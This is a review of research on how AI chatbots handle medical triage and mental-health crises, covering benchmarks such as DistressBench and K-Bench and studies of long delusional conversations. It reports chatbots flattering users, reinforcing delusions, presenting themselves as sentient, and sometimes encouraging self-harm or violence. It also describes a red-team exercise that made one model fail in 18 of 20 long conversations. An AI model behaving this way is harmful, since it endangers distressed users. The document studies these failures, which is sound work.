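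The low slopes for the course of action need careful interpretation because the simulated patients were so consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right action either in all ten runs or in none. People disagreed with each other much more. If people's accuracy ranged from 20% on the hardest vignette to 70% on the easiest, while simulated patients' accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, the slope could be at most about 0.5, even if both found exactly the same vignettes hard. A slope of 0.33 may therefore reflect moderate agreement about which vignettes are difficult. This doesn't explain the slopes for naming conditions, which are zero or slightly negative. But each line is based on only ten vignettes, so the trial could have missed a modest relationship there too.

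### Acted illnesses and old models

The participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, told reporters for an article in The Star that people may talk to chatbots differently about their own health. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency.

Participants were only pretending to be ill, which could have made the results better or worse than they would be with real patients. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts, can answer a question the vignette doesn't cover, and has a better reason to try hard than the £2.25 participants received. But a frightened person may leave things out, or ask leading questions in the hope of reassurance. The control group was acting too, so acting alone doesn't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions. It could explain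 part of the difference if pretending to be ill interferes more with a conversation than with a web search.

The age of the models is a more serious objection. Data collection ended in October 2024, and OpenAI has since phased out the version of GPT-4o used in the trial. The company told reporters that ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as the earlier version. The Decoder also points out that the trial included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that it used APIs rather than the consumer apps. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

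Newer models have mixed results when tested without human users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) covers triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 70.1% right with naturalistic prompts and 63.6% with prompts that imposed a strict answer format. A sixth, GPT-5.3 Instant, got 81.5% and 72.9%. One of the strict prompts requires the model to choose an answer even if it would normally ask clarifying questions, which rules out behaviour that might have helped the participant with the stiff neck.

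*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's dedicated health chatbot on 60 vignettes with four levels of urgency. The chatbot underestimated more than half of the medical emergencies, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). The cases differed from those in the Oxford trial, so the percentages can't be compared with GPT-4o's 64.7% to measure progress. But the results show that a 2026 product could still give bad advice about urgency even when there was no human participant who might leave out information.

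### Letting the model ask the questions

If users don't know what to mention, the model can interview them, as a doctor would. Testing this properly requires people with real symptoms, and for a long time hardly any studies used them. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of triage studies, found four that tested language models, and none let patients type in their own symptoms.

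Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, have since done this on a large scale. Through the Fitbit app, they randomly assigned 13,917 people in the US to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In one version, as in an ordinary chatbot, users decided what to mention. The other four asked for more information, using either the standard questions doctors learn (such as when the pain started and what makes it worse) or questions the model chose. Some participants also reported a diagnosis they had received from a clinician. The chatbot was counted as right if its list of five possible conditions included that diagnosis.

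The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the ordinary one. Those that asked standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Whether the model asks questions therefore seems to matter more than which questions it asks. The versions differed only in their instructions, so a model may be able to get much of the information that users leave out without any new medical knowledge. Breda and colleagues say that all the major consumer chatbots still leave the user to guide the conversation.

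Only around a third of the about 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation, so the figures describe people who were willing to finish. The diagnoses they reported could also be wrong. The main problem in comparing these results with the Oxford trial is that Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o's suggestions were much better than its users' final answers.

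Interviewing users also only works if they tolerate the questions. In Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), *Towards Better Health Conversations*, 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots, one of which had extra training to ask for context. They rated that chatbot more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, it also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, so the layout may explain some of the preference. The ratings don't measure whether the answers were right.

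### Trials with patients and communities

The most realistic test of a model-led interview took place in a Boston clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients chat with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE takes a medical history, summarises it and invites the patient to correct the summary, then presents possible diagnoses and checks that the patient has understood them. In principle, this helps both when users leave out facts and when they fail to take in advice.

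AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. However, the study had no comparison group, and clinic staff had already ruled out patients who needed emergency care. The supervising doctor also corrected any errors with the patient immediately afterwards, and every patient then had an appointment. The results show that AMIE could collect good information from real patients under supervision, but the study didn't test what those patients would have decided on their own.

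Another approach is to teach people how to use a chatbot. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 2,113 residents of 11 Chinese provinces consulted a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini. Half of them first had short lessons, with videos of 30 seconds or less on topics such as how to start a consultation. Evaluators who read the conversations rated this group's awareness of their health needs at 2.95 on average, compared with 2.34 for the others. The lessons helped people over 40 more than younger people, and city residents more than rural ones. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the results can't show whether it was better than no chatbot.

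There is some evidence about what patients do after using a symptom-assessment tool, but it may not apply to language models. Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study of an AI symptom-assessment platform by Cotte and colleagues. The study looked at the care patients intended to seek and the care they sought, and found that using the platform led to more appropriate choices. Ada's result in the German trial is consistent with this. Both suggest that a tool designed around one decision can help people make it, but that is a narrower task than a language model's, which is to answer whatever someone types.

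No one appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with current models, so it is unknown how much of the gap remains. The part caused by users leaving things out has probably narrowed where the model interviews them. There is much less evidence about whether people now recognise and act on the right suggestion. Emotional conversations may be harder than medical ones, because people may hold back what matters out of shame or fear, as well as because they don't know it is relevant. The AMIE study excluded patients whose main complaint was about mental health, and Sayres and colleagues excluded mental-health questions from their comparison of the two chatbots.

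## What crisis benchmarks contain and what their scores reward

General health benchmarks contain very few messages about suicide or self-harm, so a good score gives little information about how a model handles a crisis. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks by topic. Only 36 mentioned self-harm and 73 mentioned suicidal thoughts, together under 0.7%. Most of these were posts from a medical forum. The newest benchmarks, which include conversations with a chatbot, had five questions about self-harm and nine about suicidal thoughts.

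Nine questions are too few to reliably reveal a failure. A model that handles one such question in ten badly would still have a 39% chance of answering all nine without a mistake. The low percentage isn't really a problem, since such messages are rare in ordinary use too.

### HealthBench and two newer mental-health benchmarks

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best known of the conversational benchmarks. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. A model reads the conversation and writes the next reply, which an automated judge scores. The conversations aren't labelled by medical specialty, so a developer can report a good HealthBench score without knowing how its model did on mental health.

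*HealthBench-Psych* picks out the mental-health conversations in HealthBench. A language model screened all 5,000 conversations, and three clinicians reviewed the candidates without seeing the model's labels. They kept 610. Any developer that has already run HealthBench can calculate a mental-health score from those results.

The 20 models tested scored from 17.6% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo to 62.7% for Kimi K2.6. The next four, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 61.0% and 62.4%, and the differences among the top five are too small to be statistically reliable. Newer models didn't always score higher. Kimi K3 scored 5.9 points below Kimi K2.6, and Claude Fable 5 scored 2.9 points below Claude Opus 5.

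However, the subset is a weak measure of how models handle crises. The clinicians classified only 19 of the 610 conversations as mainly about suicide or self-harm, compared with 112 about mental health around pregnancy and birth and 84 about anxiety. If Kimi K2.6 did as well on those 19 as on the rest, dropping to zero on all of them would lower its overall score by only about two points, roughly the gap between first and fifth place.

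OpenAI responded with MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts and released in September 2026. The most detailed description of its contents comes from DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief. It lists 5,262 weighted criteria and 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, on topics ranging from everyday problems to emergencies.

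OpenAI argues that most mental-health evaluations have focused too much on emergencies, while Rajkomar and colleagues argue that health benchmarks contain too few. Both can be right, because specialised mental-health tests often consist almost entirely of crises and general health benchmarks include hardly any.

### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is one of these specialised tests, and it has enough crisis conversations to show where models fail. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, which cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and grief. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and three in nearly all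 the others. These messages stay the same whatever the model replies.

Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. They also weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. Three automated judges decide by majority vote whether the tested model's final reply meets each criterion. A criterion that the reply only partly meets counts as not met.

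The score for one reply is the weight it earned divided by the total weight:

score = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the judges decide the reply meets that criterion and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a student writes that she has failed her exams, can't see the point of anything and has started giving her things away. This conversation and its rubric are invented, but the rubric's seven dimensions are the ones DistressBench uses.

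| Criterion | Dimension | Weight | Judges in favour | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that she may be thinking about suicide | Identification | 18 | 3 of 3 | 18 |
| Gives a crisis line | Resources | 16 | 3 of 3 | 16 |
| Suggests telling her flatmate today | Resources | 12 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Offers a step that could calm her now | De-escalation | 10 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Responds warmly to the failed exams | Compassion | 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 |
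| Doesn't lecture her | Moralising | 6 | 3 of 3 | 6 |
| Suggests nothing harmful | Harmlessness | 6 | 2 of 3 | 6 |
| Explains that it isn't a clinician | Disclaimers | 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 80 | | 54 |

The reply scores 54 out of 80, or 67.5%. Each model answers every conversation three times. If the second reply also suggests telling the flatmate, it scores 66 out of 80, or 82.5%. If the third scores the same as the first, the average for this conversation is 72.5%. The model's overall score is the average across all 718 conversations.

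The median model scored 71.4% overall. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%. Ideal replies that the clinicians had edited scored 98.7%, which shows that the criteria can be met. The clinicians could see the rubric, so this score doesn't show how well a clinician would normally do.

### Avoiding harm and giving help

The overall scores combine some dimensions on which almost every model does well with others on which most do badly.

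| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responds with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifies the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates, with steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Gives disclaimers about its role | 8.3% | 84.6% |

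Models do best when they only have to avoid doing something wrong. Nearly all of them would score high on a benchmark that checked only for harmful replies, but the scores would not show how rarely they help someone calm down. Rein and colleagues criticize earlier safety tests for this. Many of those tests mainly checked whether a model refused a dangerous request, and a refusal does little for someone who has just said they want to die.

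The high score for avoiding harm depends on a narrow definition of harm, though. DistressBench counts dangerous, illegal or harmful suggestions, while ImpactBench counts a wider range of undesirable behaviours, including ones that undermine users' learning and independence. In 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The models also differed more in avoiding harm than in being helpful, the reverse of the pattern in DistressBench. Most of ImpactBench isn't about crises, so the two results don't contradict each other.

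The best model's lead also depends partly on the length of its replies. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. Longer replies tend to score higher because they have more room to meet criteria, and a simple adjustment for length would move Muse Spark 1.2 from first to seventh place. That adjustment may be too harsh, since including a crisis line and a safety plan makes a reply longer. But a person in distress may not read 747 words, and the score doesn't reflect that.

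Rein and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise what their replies had left out. They showed 22 of the models two replies to the same conversation: the model's own, which had failed a criterion, and one that met it. The models mostly preferred their own reply, but when they saw the criterion, they could usually tell which reply met it. This pattern accounted for 85% of the weight that models had lost, while cases in which a model couldn't tell the replies apart accounted for 4.1%.

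So the models generally have the knowledge that the rubric requires, but it doesn't lead them to write a different reply. Tests of emotional intelligence show the same gap between knowledge and use. The 85% figure makes the result look slightly clearer than it is, because models sometimes rejected the alternative reply for other reasons. When the researchers replaced it with another model's reply that met the criterion, models preferred the alternative 34.0% of the time, up from 10.4%. Models also often argued that they had been right to leave something out, especially a resource. Some of those arguments may be correct, but the experiment can't show which.

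### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

In the invented example, the model noticed the warning sign and gave a crisis line but didn't suggest telling the flatmate. Rein and colleagues count this as a recognition-action gap. In their data, models met every criterion for identifying the crisis in 36,337 scored conversations, but missed at least one criterion for resources in 12,824 (35.3%) of them. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

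Of 200 DistressBench gap conversations that the researchers examined, 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The usual failure was incomplete or generic guidance, so the gap does not mean that chatbots leave a third of people in crisis without help. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, published in TIME, Nix (2026) summarised new research as showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. That description would be too strong for DistressBench.

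If those 200 are typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis, and their final reply offered none in about 6%. A 2% failure rate is still serious when someone's life is at risk, but it is much lower than 35.3%.

The gap also leaves out the roughly one-third of conversations in which the model didn't fully recognise the crisis. In some of these, the model may have recognised it without saying so. The clinicians who checked the scoring agreed with each other 75.1% of the time on identification, less than on any other dimension. Their guidelines didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it, so a reply that went straight to emergency help might count as a failure to recognise the crisis.

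### What the averages hide

The median model earned 71.4% of the available weight, but the median share of conversations in which a model met every criterion was 2.3%. Even Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations. The two medians are roughly consistent because the rubrics average 9.6 criteria, and a model with an independent 71.4% chance of meeting each one would meet them all about 4% of the time.

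The 2.3% also partly reflects how the researchers made the rubrics. The language model that drafted them included a disclaimer criterion every time, and 669 of the 718 final rubrics still have one. A model that never explained that it wasn't a clinician could therefore meet every criterion in at most 49 conversations, or 7%. Most models gave such disclaimers very rarely. These criteria have little weight, so removing them raises a model's overall score by at most 3.9 points, but a reply that misses one can't count as meeting every criterion. The 2.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models give good support. A more useful figure would be the share of conversations in which a model met all the criteria that clinicians considered essential.

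An average score doesn't show how reliable a model is across repeated attempts. In the invented example, the average was 72.5%, but only one of the three replies suggested telling the flatmate, and the student would see only one of the three.

DistressBench's overall scores are very stable, varying by no more than 1.3 points across each model's three runs. Individual replies may be less stable, because a model could do worse on one conversation and better on another and still get the same average.

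An average can also combine failures that need different remedies. When the researchers reached Claude Fable 5 through an API, it returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, and each of these scored zero. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations about escalating distress but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher overall, at 71.6% against 69.4%, because it gave fewer empty responses. In the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower, at 72.6% against 74.9%.

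### K-Bench's higher scores

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favourable results. It tested 33 models from 14 providers in 125 configurations, each a combination of a model, its standing instructions and how much it reasons before replying. Each configuration had conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated users, all played by GPT-4o. The users' situations involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes in combination, though 40 users were at no risk. Many revealed the danger only gradually.

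Another copy of GPT-4o judged each whole conversation against a 47-part rubric. Overall scores ranged from 81.2 to 99.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. Clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting risk, averaged 99.8. Risk exploration averaged 79.9 and varied far more, from 22.1 to 93.1. Many models that responded supportively didn't ask enough to learn how much danger the person was in.

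The overall score mostly hides this weakness, because risk exploration is only one of seven dimensions and models did well on nearly all the others. If the dimensions counted equally, a model with 22 on risk exploration and 100 on everything else would score 89 overall. Vowels and colleagues therefore also report a score that combines only clinical judgement and risk exploration. The configurations ranged from 52.4 to 96.1 on this score, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

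An average of 99.8 could mean that models have almost mastered clinical judgement, or that the questions about it are too easy. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the full rubric and the test conversations are kept private to stop developers from training their models on them. DistressBench publishes half of its conversations with their rubrics, which lets anyone inspect them, but future models may also learn from them.

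The researchers also instructed models to act as a warm source of emotional support. In 61 matched comparisons, this raised the combined risk score in 24 and lowered it in 37, and the average change was close to zero. The largest gain was 17.9 points, for a small IBM model. The lack of an average gain isn't very surprising, because the instructions told models to let risk emerge through the conversation and didn't ask them to screen for it. Making models reason more before replying didn't help on average either.

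K-Bench's scores barely changed with the severity of the danger, averaging 96.8 overall for low-risk situations and 96.4 for imminent ones. In DistressBench, too, average scores stayed between 70.0% and 71.9% whether the person was having suicidal thoughts, making plans, acting on them or recovering afterwards. This consistency looks more reassuring in K-Bench, where scores are near the maximum, than in DistressBench, where the models missed almost 30% of the weighted criteria even in the most urgent conversations.

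### K-Bench's realism check

K-Bench's results depend on whether its simulated users resemble real ones. Vowels and colleagues compared what the simulated users said with what real people said in 50 spoken conversations with Amanda, a mental-health chatbot. They divided the users' words into pieces of about 20 words and converted each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The lists for real and simulated users overlapped substantially, and the result was similar when three other models played the users.

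However, none of the real users was at risk, because the studies of Amanda didn't allow people who presented with risk to continue. The researchers compared their conversations with simulated ones that also involved no risk. This check supports the claim that GPT-4o can imitate the wording of someone with ordinary worries, but it provides no direct evidence that GPT-4o talks like a person who is thinking about suicide or is afraid of a partner.

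Pieces of 20 words are also too short to show whether the simulated users reveal danger sooner than real people would. If they do, risk exploration is easier in K-Bench than in practice.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The difference between K-Bench's scores in the 80s and 90s and DistressBench's median of 71.4% comes largely from how the tests work.

| | DistressBench | K-Bench |
|---|---|---|
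| User's messages | Fixed, usually one or three | Written in response to the model, up to 20 turns |
| What the judges score | The final reply | The whole conversation |
| Partly met criterion | No credit | Half credit |
| Step that the conversation didn't reach | Counts as missed | Left out of the score |
| Separate dimension for risk exploration | No | Yes |
| Range of overall scores | 41 to 88 | 81 to 99 |

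These rules can give the same conversation very different scores. Suppose a man tells a chatbot he has been thinking about suicide. The chatbot gives him a crisis line in its second reply. In its last, it responds kindly and asks whether he is alone, but not whether he is in immediate danger. The conversation ends before the chatbot can help him make a safety plan. A hypothetical rubric has four equally weighted criteria: giving a crisis line, asking about immediate danger, making a safety plan and responding kindly.

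Under K-Bench's rules, the model could get full credit for the crisis line and the kindness and half credit for the question. The safety plan wouldn't count toward the total because the conversation never reached it, so the score would be 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. Under DistressBench's rules, only the kindness would earn credit, because the crisis line wasn't in the final reply and the question was only partly right. The score would be 1 out of 4, or 25%.

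It is unclear whether a benchmark should count a model's earlier replies. Rein and colleagues score only the final reply because the user ends up with that one. But a crisis line mentioned two messages earlier is still on the screen. In 21% of the multi-turn gap conversations they examined, the model had offered a route to help earlier and left it out at the end. If they had counted criteria met in any reply, another 13.5% of criteria would have been marked as met. Scoring only the final reply can also be too generous, since an earlier harmful suggestion wouldn't lower the score.

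K-Bench's rule of not penalising a model for steps it runs out of time to reach is fair, but it has a similar weakness. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that some conversations hit the limit before any safety planning or referral, so a model can score highly without showing that it can do either. Both are among the actions that DistressBench finds models leave out.

The benchmarks also reward different ways of responding. DistressBench has no separate dimension for risk exploration, and its fixed user can't answer the model's questions. A model that asks only one careful question will probably lose points for the resources it hasn't given yet. A long reply that names the danger, offers a breathing exercise and lists several services will score better. In K-Bench, the same long reply would score low on risk exploration if it asked nothing, while the model that asked a question would get an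 answer and have up to 19 more turns to use it.

A clinician might want either response, depending on the danger. Someone who has already taken steps to end their life needs emergency help at once, but someone who says they are tired of everything may first need to be asked a question. A single score can't show whether a model can distinguish these situations.

Because of these differences, a developer could draw opposite conclusions about what to improve, depending on which benchmark they used. Self-harm had the highest average score of K-Bench's four risk areas, at 92.3, but self-injury without suicidal intent had the lowest score of DistressBench's 23 categories, at 62.8%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined risk score in K-Bench but scored slightly below the median in DistressBench, partly because it sometimes did not respond.

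On both benchmarks, models are better at noticing a crisis than at responding to it. They are weaker at calming the person and giving specific help in DistressBench, and at asking about the danger in K-Bench. This shared result is more convincing than either benchmark's overall scores because the benchmarks' rules are so different.

### Less obvious signs and longer conversations

Even the finding that models notice crises well may apply mainly to people who state their distress explicitly, as users do in 77% of DistressBench's conversations. Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) found that every model tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. The models also relied on formulaic responses and often misjudged the user's context. Similarly, models tested on FACET, the emotional-intelligence benchmark, had the most trouble with feelings that people hide.

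Transluce tested 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 and found that newer ones responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear situations, such as creative writing or roleplay about suicide. For example, a user who asks for a story about a character's last day may be writing fiction or describing their own plans.

DistressBench's main test also provides little evidence of how models behave in long conversations, because its conversations have at most five user messages. Models scored lower on the multi-turn conversations (68.5%) than on the single-turn ones (74.2%), but the multi-turn situations and rubrics may have been harder. The researchers separately collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite behave badly, and succeeded in 18. The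 most common failure was sycophancy during a crisis, which occurred in 15 conversations. In ten, the model reinforced delusions or other signs of psychosis. Because the testers were trying to cause failures in a single model, these results don't measure how often ordinary long conversations go wrong.

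## Short exchanges and conversations that last for weeks

Most crisis benchmarks stop after a few messages, but a delusional spiral can run to hundreds. Models scored lower on DistressBench's multi-turn conversations than on its single-turn ones, even though the multi-turn conversations were short. A good first reply is weak evidence that the hundredth will be good, because by then the user may be much more distressed or much more certain of something untrue, and the model's earlier replies may be making its new ones worse.

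### How a pattern carries on

If a conversation already contains 50 replies that treat a user's theory as a breakthrough, the next reply is likely to do the same.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in simulated conversations built from series of related questions. In one set, the user suggested a wrong answer each time. Three models with public weights gave a sycophantic reply 25% of the time when their previous reply had been sycophantic, and 11% of the time when it hadn't. Refusals carried over more strongly. The models refused a request 90% of the time after refusing the previous one, and 33% of the time after answering it.

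To compare behaviours, the researchers add the probability that a behaviour repeats to the probability that its absence repeats. If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. For sycophancy about wrong answers it is 0.25 + 0.89 = 1.14, and for refusals it is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. So early caution, like early flattery, can persist in a conversation. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns.

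Part of the effect may come from the questions themselves, because the researchers placed similar ones next to each other, and similar questions may provoke the same behaviour even if the history has no effect on the model. The carryover shrank when they shuffled the questions so that the topics were unrelated, which is consistent with influence from either the history or the questions. A conversation in which someone returns to the same theory every night is closer to the unshuffled version.

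The user's confidence in a belief can also grow from one round to the next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model this formally in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each round, a perfectly rational user states an opinion, the chatbot responds either impartially or sycophantically, and the user's confidence changes. They define a catastrophic spiral as the user becoming almost certain of something false within a set number of rounds.

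Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that strangers are sending them coded messages, and each agreeable reply from a model raises the odds by a fifth. One reply takes them to just under 12%, which looks harmless. Twelve replies take them to about 50%, and 25 replies to more than 90%. Real people don't update their beliefs this neatly, but a single-turn test would catch only the first step and miss the cumulative effect.

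In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) use "narrative debt" to mean what builds up when a chatbot leaves a delusional belief unchallenged, making it harder to intervene later. They tested six models with simulated users. In delusional conversations, 73% to 81% of the emotionally validating replies from the open-source models also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. The figure was below 5% for both proprietary models, so a model can respond warmly to someone's fear without agreeing about its cause.

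### Signs that appear over days

Danger can also be hard to see early in a conversation, when there are few signs of it. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote a 30-message script in which a stressed, isolated and sleep-deprived man slowly develops psychotic beliefs, some about the AI itself. They sent one message a day to each of 15 models in late 2025. Four trained psychology students rated every reply on a four-point scale, from naive engagement with the man's ideas to a stable understanding of them as a mental-health problem.

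| Model | First treats it as a mental-health problem | Does so stably from | First advises stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | Day 29 |
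| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never |

A test that ended after six days would have produced the same result for GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would also have missed the change in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose replies became more supportive and offered more psychological interpretation as the man got worse, but never treated his beliefs as a sign of illness.

A model can intervene too early. Sterna and colleagues describe Haiku 4.5's response as premature because it told the man to stop using the chatbot while his experiences were still mild. Someone who gets that reply on the third day may open a different app instead. The two GPT-5.1 models offered plenty of emotional support but never suggested a break. Opus 4.5 offered support and also advised stepping away, which seems the most useful of the three approaches for an isolated person, though the raters agreed only weakly about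 how supportive replies were.

Most of the models in this study got better at recognising the problem as the conversation went on, but the later messages were also much more alarming, so this doesn't show that long conversations help. The man's messages were the same whatever the model wrote. Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might give somewhat different days.

### Developers' own tests of long conversations

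In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

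Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of deliberately difficult long conversations. The accompanying chart covers conversations in which users ask for self-harm instructions. Withholding those instructions is essential, but a model can do that every time and still fail to discourage suicide or question a delusion.

In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

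Anthropic's figures are more informative because the company put the same models through short and long tests. Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) reports how often three models responded appropriately about suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Simulated multi-turn conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
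| Replay of a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score almost the same on single messages, but they are 30 points apart in multi-turn conversations and 55 points apart in the replay. Anyone choosing between them on the single-turn score would miss these larger differences.

The columns don't measure the effect of length, because each test used different situations and standards. The replay was meant to be especially hard. Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button, many of them with older models that had responded badly, and had the newer model continue from the middle. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving. Opus 4.5 still did slightly better on the replay than in the simulated conversations.

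The same method gave much worse results for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of replayed conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and didn't select ones with bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic still concludes that all three models have significant room for improvement. Opus 4.5 had done very well on Anthropic's simulated test of sycophancy, in which another model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges. Apparently, a model can avoid starting a sycophantic pattern but still continue an existing one.

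Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, wrote a long conversation with a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation. They tested five models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini carried the highest risk, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. The study simulated only one user, so the ranking could be different for someone with another kind of belief.

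### Chat logs from 19 people

In a Stanford-led study of real delusional spirals, published in March 2026, Moore and colleagues gathered 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The participants came through a public survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. One person supplied 121,415 of the messages, or 31%.

The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, which are labels for what a message does. For example, one code covers chatbot messages that claim the user or their ideas have historic or cosmic importance. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted each message.

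The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages. The paper also gives a lower figure, more than 70%, beside a chart that counts each participant equally. Both figures use a broad definition of sycophancy. One of the most common behaviours it includes is summarising what the user has just said, which counsellors also do. This appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. Claims of grand significance, which appeared in 37.5%, are more worrying. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

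These percentages may be too high. When people checked the model's labels, the majority agreed with it 77.9% of the time, and most of its errors were false positives. In 280 checks of randomly chosen messages, the model applied the code 49 times and the human majority 25 times. The error rate varies between codes, so there's no simple way to correct the totals.

The researchers checked suicidal and violent disclosures more carefully. Two of them read every user message that the model had flagged as either, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent disclosures. Disclosures that the model missed aren't in the counts.

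| What the chatbot did next | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

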